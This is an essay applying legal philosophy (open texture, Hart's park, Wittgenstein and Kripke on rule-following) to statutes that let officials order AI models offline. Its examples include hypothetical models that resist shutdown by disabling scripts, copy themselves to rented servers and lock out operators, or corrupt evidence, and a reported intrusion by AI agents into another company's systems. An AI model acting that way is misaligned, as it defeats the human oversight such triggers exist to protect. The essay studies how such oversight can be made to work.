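# Open Texture and the Application Problem for AI Emergency Triggers

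## What is an AI emergency trigger, and what is the application problem?

An emergency trigger is a condition, written in advance, that permits or requires extraordinary measures when it is met. In artificial intelligence (AI), the measures under discussion include ordering a company to cut off access to a model or to switch it off. Pre-authorization means granting emergency powers in advance, for use once the trigger is met.

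An emergency trigger, like any rule, does not itself settle whether a particular case falls under it, so somebody has to examine the case and decide. This is the application problem, which philosophers of law would recognise as an old difficulty. It matters here because deciding that an emergency trigger has been met unlocks powers that nobody holds in ordinary times.

### The parts of a trigger

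A hypothetical statute might let the minister for technology order a model's developer to take it offline for up to thirty days if the model resists an instruction to shut down. A court would have to review the order within ten days.

The condition is that a model resists an instruction to shut down. The finding is the official statement that a particular case meets the trigger. Here the minister makes the finding and is therefore the interpreter, the person or body whose finding counts. The finding activates a power, in this case to order the model offline. The thirty days and the court limit that power.

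The legal consequences follow from the finding that a model has resisted, whether or not that finding is true. The finding is easy to overlook because the wording goes straight from the condition to the power, but resistance alone does not trigger the power. A model might resist on Monday and the minister might learn of it on Thursday, or never. The minister might also find resistance where there was none, and the developer would still have to comply until the court intervened.

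The word "may" lets a minister who has found resistance still leave the model running. The drafters gave the minister this discretion deliberately and could remove it by writing "must", but the minister would still have to judge whether the model had resisted.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the phrase "kill switch" hides all this by making stopping an AI system sound like an engineering task. He says a working power to stop requires settling what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. The last two questions concern the finding. His simplest example is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without expertise. In February 2026 a man fell and was caught in the steps of an escalator at a station in Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without connecting the danger to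 their power to stop the escalator, before a transit employee stopped it. The man died ten days later.

Drafters give the limit less attention than they give the power. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

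### Why write the rule beforehand?

Advocates of pre-authorization have two worries, delay and abuse.

Delay is a worry because AI systems act so quickly. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* contrasts an industrial accident, which unfolds over hours or days, with an AI malfunction that could spread across connected networks in minutes. Legislatures move much more slowly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the US House of Representatives had one week left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections. Two months earlier, AI agents belonging to OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Courts and agencies act faster than legislatures, but Perez thinks they are weak against catastrophic harms that unfold before anyone can build a record.

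Settling the response early is therefore appealing. Chatham House, the London policy institute, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements because decision-makers in a crisis have little time and should not negotiate from scratch. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, which concluded that the British government lacks the legal powers it would need to intervene. Some AI developers have already adopted a private version, the "if-then commitment", under which a dangerous capability (the "if") obliges the company to take specified precautions (the "then"). As Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), such a commitment fixes who acts and how without anyone having to predict when. They want states, too, to know who will act, and how, well before any threshold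 is crossed.

A recent case illustrates the worry about abuse. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards, which Anthropic said was narrow and already known. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but called the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts" and urged Congress to set standards and a defined process.

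No published text specified how dangerous a bypass had to be before the government could act, so the two sides had no common standard to argue about. A trigger would have given them one that a court could have held the government to, but it would not have ended the argument. Days before the order, as Rozenshtein recounts, Anthropic's chief executive had proposed letting the government block models found, after outside assessment, "to present unacceptable risks". Under that wording, officials would still have had to judge whether this bypass made the risk unacceptable. The phrase "imminent catastrophic risk", which WLRN quotes from the FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026, would require a similar judgment.

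The application problem therefore bears on both worries. A trigger gives little protection against abuse if its interpreter can read it however they like. It also no longer speeds up the response if there are many interpreters and they cannot agree. Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block coordinated action, as it has in climate negotiations.

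### Three doubts about one case

A minister who hears that a model has resisted an instruction to shut down might hesitate for quite different reasons, and what would help depends on the reason.

Suppose an operator sends the shutdown instruction at 2:00 and the model is still running at 2:05. The model may have disabled the shutdown script, the instruction may never have arrived, or an unrelated program may have restarted the model. This is a doubt about what happened, and evidence such as logs, witness accounts or a forensic examination can help resolve it.

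The evidence may come late. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and by Perez's account OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An AI emergency may at first look like an ordinary outage. Perez adds that a capable AI system, unlike an escalator or a train, can corrupt the evidence needed to decide whether to stop it. The doubt in these cases is still factual rather than philosophical, because the minister could learn what the model did if the records were good enough.

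Even if the records are complete, and show that the model rewrote the script only because an earlier instruction had told it to repair any script that contained errors, there can still be doubts about what the words of the condition mean. Does "resists" require that the model was trying to stay on, or is it enough that its conduct had that effect? Whose instruction counts, the developer's or any customer's? If one copy stops and a thousand others keep running, has "the model" shut down? The remedy for these doubts is drafting, and a well-advised legislature would define "resists". The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before the US House, has a condition close to the invented one, which uses the words "sabotage of, or interference with" a lawful instruction to shut down.

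*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident calls for an international response to ten real and structured incidents. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, but less well where the definitions were inadequate. Two incidents, one involving non-consensual deepfakes and the other psychological harm to chatbot users, did not reach "severe" in any single category of the written scale, although regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe. The scale had no way to add up moderate harms across categories, a flaw in its wording that could be fixed by redrafting.

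Gomez and colleagues conclude that a trigger can work only if data and definitions are in place first. The data are needed to establish what happened, and the definitions to establish what the trigger's words mean. Suppose the minister has both. The statute says that a model resists an instruction if it takes any action that prevents or delays carrying the instruction out. The model was moving a hospital's patient records from one system to another when the operator told it to shut down. It spent four minutes finishing the batch it had begun, to avoid corrupting the records, and then stopped. Nobody disputes the logs or wants a different definition.

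The third doubt is whether the model resisted. One official says it did, because it kept working after an order to stop. Another says it was following the order the whole time, because finishing the batch was part of shutting down properly. The second view is a serious one. Perez notes that in some process plants an abrupt stop can cause the release it was supposed to prevent, and the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to come to a halt "in a safe state". The officials' disagreement about whether these facts fall under these words is the application problem in its pure form.

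Someone may object that this is just the doubt about meaning again, since officials who really agreed on what "delays" means would agree about the hospital. That is partly right, because the legislature could settle the hospital case by adding that completing a batch does not count as resistance. But the officials agreed on every definition anyone had offered them, and they could have gone on agreeing until this case arrived. Officials would then have to apply the amendment too, and decide whether it covers a batch that takes nine hours, or one that the model started a second after the instruction came. A drafter can answer such questions only once someone has thought to ask them, while the minister has to answer whichever one comes up on the day it does.

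Many cases raise no such doubt. If a model copies itself to a rented server and locks its operators out, any competent official would conclude that it has resisted, though the minister must still make the finding.

### Two claims

The application problem invites two claims about emergency triggers, and people easily slide from one to the other.

1. No emergency trigger can do without judgement.
2. Pre-authorization therefore only moves the sovereign decision to the interpreter.

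The argument for the first claim draws on two ideas. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words in rules have a core of plain cases and a penumbra of disputable ones, where whoever applies the rule has to choose whether it covers the case. The rule-following regress, which goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, is the argument that if applying a rule required a further rule, that rule would require another, without end.

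"Judgement" here may mean only that somebody has to recognise the case as one the trigger covers, as with the model that locks its operators out. It may also mean that somebody has to choose between readings that the text leaves open, as with the hospital. Every case could require recognition while only a few require such a choice, so an argument that judgement is always needed in the first sense does not establish that it is always needed in the second.

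The second claim belongs to the tradition of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party. He held in *Political Theology* (1922) that no legal norm can fix in advance when an extreme danger to the state exists, so whoever decides on this "exception" is sovereign. That decision covers both whether an exception exists and what to do about it. Applied to AI, the claim is that a legislature that writes a trigger merely gives the minister the sovereign's power to decide both, while believing it has bound the executive.

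That conclusion may turn out to be right about some triggers, but it does not follow from the first claim, even if the stronger reading of that claim is true.

Someone can exercise judgement without being free to decide either way. A doctor who certifies a death makes a judgement, sometimes a hard one, and the certificate has legal consequences, but the doctor does not decide who is dead. If the patient were alive, the doctor would have made a mistake, and others could show it. The need for judgement makes a minister who interprets an emergency trigger sovereign only if the minister's finding cannot be mistaken, or stands however mistaken it is.

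The inference is also invalid. Even if every finding needs someone to judge it, the same person or body need not judge them all, just as everyone has a mother but not the same one. The minister judges first and the court judges afterwards. One of them may always have the last word in practice, or ten days may be so long that the court's judgment comes too late to matter. But these are additional premises that need evidence about particular institutions.

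Schmitt's sovereign decides what to do as well as whether to do it, while the minister in the invented statute gets only one power, over one model, for thirty days. Schmitt's exception is also a danger for which existing law makes no provision, whereas a trigger is such a provision. A defender of the second claim might reply that a minister who controls the finding could also stretch the power or renew it every thirty days. That could happen, but the need for judgement does not show that it will.

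Editing the statute shows how much these missing premises matter. If it left out the court and the thirty days, and let the minister take "whatever measures seem necessary" once a model has resisted an instruction to shut down, the second claim would look much more plausible. Yet the wording of the condition would be the same, and applying it would require just as much judgement.

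## Why can no wording settle every case in advance?

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in his 1945 paper "Verifiability" that no amount of redrafting can produce a definition that settles every case in advance. On his view, a legislature could amend its statute after the dispute over the hospital records, and again after the next surprise, and the minister might still have to judge whether "resists" or "shut down" applied, even when everyone agreed on what had happened.

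### Waismann's cat

Waismann was thinking about meaning and observation, not law. He had belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who held that a statement has meaning only if some observation could test it. Some philosophers hoped to go further and translate every statement about material objects into statements about what an observer would see, hear and feel. Waismann thought nobody could ever complete such a translation.

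According to *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019), a term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor the facts determine whether the term applies. Suppose someone finds what seems to be a cat, but it later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life in conditions where ordinary cats stay dead. More evidence about the animal might not settle whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. The established use of "cat" doesn't settle it either, because nobody has ever had to classify such a creature.

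Waismann had other examples. A friend vanishes as you reach out to shake his hand, and a few seconds later he is back and you can grasp it. A being looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only one span tall. Gold was the most ambitious example, since chemists could identify it precisely by the lines in its spectrum. Waismann imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new sort of radiation. To the protest that such things do not happen he replied that they might, which was all his argument required. (The idea was not wholly his own. Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces it to Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had access to.)

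*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) sets out the reasoning behind the examples step by step. We can always add another detail to a description of a real thing, so no such description is complete. A definition tells us in which circumstances to use a term, and since we cannot describe all the circumstances, the definition is incomplete too. No set of observations can therefore conclusively verify a statement that uses the term. Waismann exempted mathematical terms, which he thought had a "closed" texture, because we can say exactly what a natural number is even if we cannot check every one. A legislature could put numbers into an emergency trigger, but it would still need empirical terms for the machines or events the trigger covers.

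Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because we already know of cases where people hesitate to use them, and we can fix that by setting a cutoff. Shapiro and Roberts, for example, suggest agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. A term can have open texture even if it is definite in every case anyone has met. No cutoff can remove it, because nobody knows what kind of case will raise the next doubt.

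The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives a more realistic example than the cat: the word "mother". It was not a vague word. The woman who produced the ovum also carried the child, and usually brought it up, so speakers rarely had to ask which of these facts made her the mother. Then technology made it possible for one woman to produce the ovum and another to carry the child. Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which woman is the "real" mother, since the established use of the word doesn't settle the question. Shapiro and Roberts observe that people often use a term on the assumption that certain things go together, and that open texture can appear when they don't. Afterwards, people can easily decide the case, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother", but some open texture can remain after each of these repairs.

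Many philosophers would object to Waismann's choice of gold as an example. On a view associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of what we have been calling gold, and scientists can discover that nature. The strange radiating metal either has it or lacks it, whatever we are inclined to say. Shapiro and Roberts do not try to refute this view, but they doubt that it applies as widely as its defenders suppose, because how we classify things depends on our purposes. A cook, for example, puts tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist puts them with oranges. The view is in any case little help to someone drafting an emergency trigger, because "shut down" and "resists an instruction" do not name substances with a hidden nature that scientists could discover.

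Even so, Waismann shows only that an undecided case is always possible. A statute might be enacted and later repealed without one ever arising.

### Hart's park

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes, which have some features of the standard case and lack others. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the unclear ones its penumbra. He expected unclear cases to keep arising in practice because nature and human invention would go on producing variants of the standard case.

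Hart argued that somebody has to take responsibility for deciding cases in the penumbra, because the facts do not come with a label that classifies a toy car, for example, as a vehicle. Logic does not settle the question either. A judge can use it to work out what follows if roller skates are vehicles, but not to determine whether they are.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took his example from *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which a man had taken a stolen aeroplane across a state line. A federal statute made it a crime to do this with a stolen motor vehicle, and its definition covered any self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails. The Supreme Court still had to decide whether an aeroplane was a vehicle, and held that it was not. Aeroplanes already existed when Congress passed the statute in 1919, so the question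 was foreseeable, but the drafters had not dealt with it.

In chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law*, Hart gave two causes for this predicament. One is ignorance of fact. If the world had a finite number of features and we knew every way they could combine, a legislature could provide for each combination beforehand, but our world is not like that.

The other cause is indeterminacy of aim. The people who banned vehicles had decided that peace and quiet mattered more than the convenience of driving through, but the question of whether it also mattered more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car had not come up. When it does, somebody has to choose between the two interests, because the original aim doesn't settle the question. Similarly, the legislators in the hospital case wanted operators to be able to stop a model, and no doubt they also wanted hospitals to keep their records intact.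 Until a case brought these aims into conflict, they had no need to decide how many minutes a shutdown could be delayed to keep the records intact.

Drafters could try to settle cases in advance by fiat. A statute might provide that any delay of more than one second is resistance, whatever the reason. Hart accepted that drafters can achieve certainty this way, but only by deciding cases whose details they do not know. He described a judge who picks out three features of an ordinary car (it normally runs on land, it can carry a person, it can propel itself) and treats them as the meaning of "vehicle" everywhere. That judge would have to ban the electric toy car and admit the bicycle. A default clause could require the minister to treat every doubtful case as falling outside the trigger, but the minister would still have to judge which cases are doubtful.

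This does not make decisions in the penumbra arbitrary. Hart thought that judges should decide such cases by reference to social aims, not blindly, but he insisted that they are still making a choice. A rival view treats those aims as part of the rule itself, so that the judge only draws out what was already there. Hart replied that we can describe everything judges do without this idea, which he found mysterious, and that it would make every legal question look like a penumbral one.

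Hart took the phrase "open texture" from Waismann and credited him in an endnote, but scholars disagree about whether he meant the same thing by it. According to the legal philosopher Brian Bix, whom Ogleznev quotes, Waismann was writing about language in general, while Hart was concerned with problems in applying and interpreting rules. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that the two men described different phenomena, and partly blames translation for the confusion. Waismann's German phrase means "porosity of concepts", and because the English version left out "of concepts", lawyers could speak of the open texture of law itself. Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, thinks the difference is one of degree. Hart's example of roller skates is easy to foresee, unlike Waismann's gigantic cat, but no sharp line separates the two kinds of case, and Waismann also used ordinary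 examples, such as the word "intelligent".

Zeifert may be right about the semantics, but the difference between Hart's examples and Waismann's matters to a drafter. A legislature could easily list bicycles, skates and aeroplanes and deal with each, so someone who relied on Hart's examples alone could not answer the suggestion that we should just draft better. Waismann's cases supply an answer because drafters would not think to list them. One could object that nothing like his examples will ever happen, but Hart's point about human invention meets that objection. The point is strong for AI, where developers keep building things that did not exist when the drafters wrote the rule.

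### The truck on the pedestal

Hart assumed that at least the core cases of a rule were settled. Lon Fuller, a professor at Harvard, disagreed. Suppose, he wrote, that a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but does the rule exclude it? Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and fidelity to law*, argued that we interpret a whole provision by looking for its objective, not by working from the standard instances of single words. If Fuller is right, nobody can tell whether the rule covers even a truck without asking what the rule is for.

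A shutdown statute could easily cover a case it was never meant to cover. For example, researchers might train a small model on a sealed machine to refuse shutdown instructions, so they can study what happens inside it when it refuses. When they send the instruction and the model refuses, it has resisted as plainly as any model could, but a government that closed the experiment for thirty days would be obstructing people who are trying to make shutdown work.

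Schauer answers that literal meaning can decide a case even when the result is bad. The truck is a vehicle, so the words of the rule exclude it, though that result may be silly. The example troubles us only because we can see what the words require before we ask about the rule's purpose. Whether officials should follow the words in such a case is a separate question about how formal a legal system ought to be, and the answer may differ from one system to another.

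Schauer has the stronger argument here, at least on whether words can settle anything. Officials do not need to bend the word "resists" to deal with the sealed experiment, because under the invented statute the minister "may" order the model offline. The minister can find that the model resisted and still leave it online.

Fuller's argument is more worrying in the opposite direction, when purpose extends a power beyond its words. A model might help a customer design a pathogen but shut down whenever anyone asks. No one could describe it as resisting. But if the statute's purpose is to protect the public from dangerous models, and purpose governs even the plain cases, the minister has an argument for using the power anyway. Fuller would presumably answer that this provision has a narrower purpose. That may be so, but the minister and the developer would then argue about how broadly to state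 the purpose, and the words would no longer settle the dispute. Purpose is still useful in the penumbra, where Schauer notes that Fuller's approach was, in theory, more constraining than Hart's. Anyone who fears abuse of emergency powers might sensibly want Fuller's method for the hospital case and Hart's for the pathogen case.

### Rules that end in "unless"

The sealed experiment also suggests that a rule may need exceptions that nobody has written down. Hart gave an example from morality. You promise to visit a friend, but on the day you find that keeping the promise would mean neglecting someone who is dangerously ill. You may then break the promise. Hart thought nobody could list all such exceptions, but he denied that this leaves us free to keep or break promises as we like, because a rule that ends with the word "unless" is still a rule.

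Holton (2010) points out in *The Exception Proves the Rule* that open texture cannot explain why a promise sometimes does not bind. A promise may fail to bind even when there is no doubt that you made it.

How, then, should the sentence that begins with "unless" end? A full list of exceptions is impossible if Hart is right. "Keep your promises unless there is reason not to" is trivial. Holton's way out is a clause that refers to other moral rules without listing them. In simplified form, one moral argument supersedes another if it takes in all the same facts and at least one more, and reaches an incompatible verdict. "This was a killing, so it was wrong" gives way to "this was a killing in self-defence, so it was not wrong". Holton then adds a premise that he calls "That's it", which asserts that no true rule and facts supersede the ones already in the argument:

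1. This is a killing.
2. If an act is a killing, and That's it, you may not do it.
3. That's it.
4. So you may not do this.

The third line requires judgement, because there is no complete list to check it against. But a critic can show that it is false by producing the further fact and the further rule. Someone who asserts it is therefore not free to decide either way, even though no text specifies when they can stop looking.

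Holton develops this account for morality first, then argues that legal positivists, who hold that a law need not pass a moral test to be law, can accept it too. Statutes complicate the account because listing some exceptions can suggest that there are no others. Holton traces this idea, that the exception proves the rule, to Cicero's defence of Balbus, a man from Gades whose Roman citizenship was under challenge. Rome's treaties with some other peoples forbade it to make them citizens. Cicero argued that these prohibitions were exceptions, so citizenship was lawful where a treaty, like the one with Gades, contained none. Similarly, if the legislature amends the shutdown statute to excuse a model that is finishing a batch of hospital records, a developer's opponents could argue that it meant to excuse nothing else. Lord Kenyon, an English judge, warned in 1792 that this does not always follow,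 because anxious legislators sometimes insert an exception for a case that the rule would never have covered. Still, each exception that drafters add may make it harder to claim one that the statute doesn't list.

### Shutting down a model

Suppose the minister orders a developer to shut a model down for thirty days, and the developer claims to have complied. Is the term "shut down" precise enough to settle whether it has?

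A model told to shut down might finish its task first, and it is vague how long it can take before it has failed to comply. Any computer takes a moment to save its files, and nobody would count that as a failure. A model that keeps working for nine hours has not shut down when told to. We already know that people would hesitate over some delays between these two. A sixty-second deadline would remove the vagueness, just as a cutoff of 1.835 metres would for "tall". But it would also count the hospital model, which took four minutes, as having failed to shut down, and the legislature might regret that.

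Suppose the model stops at once and stays off for ten days, until an automatic recovery system restores a backup from the day before the order. The restored model has no record of any instruction to stop, and it resumes its old task halfway through. One official says the model is running again, so the developer has broken the order. Another says the model that received the order is still off, and this is a different model, about which the minister has made no finding. The term "shut down" was first used for machines such as lathes, which nobody can restore to yesterday's condition from a copy. A lathe that carries on from where it was stopped is also the same machine. Restoring a model from a backup separates these two conditions, much as the conditions for being a "mother" were separated. The case is open-textured because past use of the term does not settle which official is right.

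A drafter who has read the last paragraph can add a clause about backups, and the case it describes will then be no harder than the others. Any published example of open texture has this defect, because somebody has already foreseen it. We therefore cannot give examples of the cases that will cause a minister real trouble.

In the remaining case, the developer stops the model in one data centre while an identical copy keeps answering customers from another. This is a core case, because any engineer, customer or official would agree that a model still taking their requests has not shut down. The case would be harder if, for example, the copy belonged to a stranger who had downloaded it a year ago and altered it since, but that does not make the original case hard.

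People who study rules professionally tend to forget that most cases are easy. Hart complained that American lawyers had become preoccupied with the penumbra, and Schauer explains that this can happen because disputes with an obvious answer seldom reach court. Karl Llewellyn, one of the legal realists Hart was criticising, said that litigated cases bear about the same relation to ordinary disputes as homicidal mania does to normal life. Discussions of AI triggers may rely on an even less representative sample, since many of their cases were invented to be hard.

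The use of any empirical term may leave some case undecided, but it does not follow that it leaves every case undecided. The backup would not puzzle us if we had no idea what it was to shut something down. As Hart put it, if there are borderlines, "there must first be lines". A rule without lines would amount to what he called scorer's discretion, a game whose only scoring rule is whatever the scorer says. How often a minister would meet a hard case depends on the trigger's wording and on how quickly developers build things that its drafters had never seen.

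## Does applying a rule always need a further rule?

Suppose a legislature overcame open texture and had a written rule for every possible case. In *Algorithms and adjudication* (2023), Lucy quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who in 1921 thought such a code would be the ideal legal system if we could have it. A minister using the code would still have to work out which rule covered a given case. If a further rule matched cases to rules, the minister would have to apply that rule too, and so on. This is the rule-following regress. If nothing stops it, no rule ever settles any case, and the trouble with emergency triggers has little to do with surprising cases.

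### Kant's doctor and Carroll's tortoise

Immanuel Kant gave an early version of the regress in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He defined judgment as the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule" (translation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*). He argued that logic cannot teach us to do this, because it could only offer another rule, which we would also need judgment to apply. He concluded that judgment is a talent that people can exercise but cannot be taught.

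A doctor, a judge or a statesman may therefore know many excellent rules and still blunder when using them. Kant gave two explanations. Some people understand a rule in general but lack the natural ability to see whether a particular case belongs under it, which Kant called stupidity and thought incurable. Others have the ability but have not had enough examples and real practice. Even a clever minister might be in this second position when facing the first AI emergency. Kant still thought that a doctor who misapplies a rule has made a mistake, so rules do not leave us free to do as we like.

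Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) raises a different difficulty, about what happens after we have judged the case. According to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to the dialogue (2017), nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. Achilles has written down a short argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
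- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks why it must accept Z. Achilles says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, once Achilles has written it down as a further premise, C, but asks again why it must accept Z. Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later he is still writing, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached step one thousand and one, with several million to go.

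A stubborn developer could argue as the Tortoise does. The law lets the minister order a model offline if it has resisted an instruction to shut down, and the developer admits that this model has resisted. The developer then asks for the rule that takes us from these two statements to the conclusion that the minister may order this model offline. No court would accept this, and rightly so. Achilles goes wrong when he agrees to write the step down as a premise, because each new premise only gives him a longer list to reason from. The Tortoise already has the premises it needs but refuses to draw the conclusion, which people who can reason are able to do. Peter Winch, a philosopher of social science, argued more broadly in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that no set of explicit rules can sum up a human activity.

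### The pupil who adds two

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) brings both difficulties together by comparing a rule to a sign-post. How do we know to go the way the finger points and not the opposite way? A second sign could explain the first, but a traveller could misread that too.

Wittgenstein's best-known example is a pupil learning to write out number series. When the teacher says "+2", the pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on, and passes every test up to 1000. But when he continues past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and he answers that he went on in the same way. Going back over the earlier examples doesn't help, because he agrees with all of them. He naturally understands the order as we would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 ...".

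Why is the pupil wrong? The teacher may say that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000. But she probably did not think of that step when she gave the order, and certainly not of every later one. She may instead say that she meant him always to write the next number but one, and that all the steps follow from this. But the pupil can take that sentence in his own way too. Wittgenstein remarks that it would "almost be more correct" to say that every step needs a new decision than that it needs a new intuition.

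Wittgenstein does not stop at that remark, though it will appeal to anyone who thinks that officials are really free to decide as they please. A few pages later he states the paradox in full. If we can make any action accord with a rule, we can also make it conflict with the rule, so it makes no sense to speak of accord or conflict. He immediately calls this a misunderstanding, which arises because we keep offering one interpretation after another. By "interpretation" he means replacing one expression of a rule with another. He says there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that it shows itself in what we call obeying a rule, or going against it, in actual cases. People have learned to react to sign-posts in a certain way, and there is a custom of using them. My reasons for following a rule as I do soon run out, and then I act without reasons. Wittgenstein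 says that he obeys the rule "blindly", which seems to mean that he does not choose between different readings of it.

Glüer and Wikforss (2009) write in *Es braucht die Regel nicht* that the lesson of these remarks is "far from settled". The most influential reading is also the most alarming.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, set out that reading in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, summarises his example. Suppose I have so far added only numbers smaller than 57, and someone asks me for 68 + 57. I answer 125. A sceptic then asks how I know that I have not always used "+" for a different function, called quus:

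- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

If I have always meant quus, I should now answer 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic grants that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and that I remember perfectly everything I have done. He asks what fact about me made it true that I meant plus and not quus. He already knows that I will answer 125, so the fact must also show that I ought to.

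My past answers cannot supply this fact, because they fit both functions. I never told myself what to say about 68 + 57. In a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke observes that I gave myself only a finite number of examples. Perhaps I instead learned a general method, such as adding two heaps of marbles by pushing them together and counting. The sceptic replies that by "count" I meant "quount", which gives 5 for any heap formed by pushing together two heaps if either had 57 marbles or more. The counting rule, like the second sign-post, is as open to misreading as the rule it was meant to explain.

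A more promising suggestion is that I meant plus because I was disposed to answer 125. Kripke had three objections to this. Some numbers are too long for me to take in before I die, so I have no disposition to give their sum. I am also disposed to make mistakes, and someone who often forgets to carry a digit does not therefore mean some other function by "+". Finally, the sceptic asked what I should say, and my dispositions only determine what I would say.

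### Twenty findings and the next case

The same puzzle arises for a trigger. Suppose a statute lets the minister act after an "incident", which it defines as damage by an AI model to someone else's computers. Officials have examined twenty cases and found an incident in twelve. All twenty cases involved fewer than 57 damaged computers. Then a model damages 68 computers at a bank, and the minister finds that this is an incident.

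The developer's lawyer objects that officials have always used "incident" to mean damage by an AI model to someone else's computers if fewer than 57 computers are involved, and an eclipse of the moon otherwise. This case involves at least 57 computers and there was no eclipse, so she says there was no incident. All twenty findings fit her definition as well as they fit the minister's. If the minister reads the statute aloud, the lawyer will say that officials have always understood "damage" in a similarly odd way.

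Now suppose she offers a second definition, that an incident is damage to someone else's computers by a model that its own developer is running. The developer was running the model in all twenty cases, so the past findings fit this definition too. At the bank, however, the model was a copy that a university had downloaded. She has a point here, because the statute allows the minister to order the developer to take the model offline, and such an order may be of little use if somebody else is running it. Officials might disagree about this in good faith.

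Officials can argue about the university's copy from the statute's wording, its other sections, and what the legislature was trying to achieve. These arguments wouldn't help with the eclipse, because the lawyer would give an odd meaning to every word of them, but nobody is really in doubt about the eclipse. The sceptical puzzle arises for every word in every case, yet it leaves no official unsure what to do. The university's copy would leave many officials unsure, but it is an unusual case. The puzzle therefore doesn't show that officials are always as unsure as they would be about the university's copy.

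### Does the community settle it?

Kripke thought the sceptic was right that there is no fact of the kind he asks for, but he also thought we can go on talking about what people mean. On the account he found in Wittgenstein, we may say that someone means plus by "+" if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. If a child answers 5 to 68 + 57, we correct her, and if she keeps doing it, we say she has not grasped addition. Similarly, officials, engineers and judges who agree about what counts as an incident may say that a minister who agrees with them is following the statute and that the lawyer waiting for an eclipse is not.

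Wright (1984) allows that a community can give us a "thinner" notion of correct use. But he thinks a community is no better than a single speaker at fixing meanings that settle the right answer in advance, whatever anyone goes on to say. It is hard to disagree, since the sceptic can ask whether all of us meant quus rather than plus.

Applying a trigger also raises the question of which community's agreement counts as the standard. Over ten years, an agency's staff might come to treat every slow shutdown as resistance, while engineers and judges elsewhere would not. We would want to say that the staff had drifted away from the statute, but their perfect agreement with one another gives us no basis for saying so.

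John McDowell, in "Wittgenstein on Following a Rule" (1984), argued that Kripke misread Wittgenstein, who calls the paradox a misunderstanding in the same section that states it. The paradox depends on the assumption that we understand a rule by interpreting it. Without that assumption, there is no gap between the rule and the action for the community's agreement to fill. Someone who has grown up with sign-posts sees which way to go without having to interpret them. McDowell also warned against describing a practice as nothing more than people who happen to react alike, since that would lose the difference between correct and incorrect uses of a rule, which we were trying to explain.

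Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker reached a similar conclusion in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984). They argued that part of knowing what "add two" means is knowing that 1002 comes after 1000, so we do not first grasp the rule and then look for something to connect it to this step. They also denied that following a rule requires a community. A man alone on an island could follow one if, for example, he regularly checked and corrected his own work.

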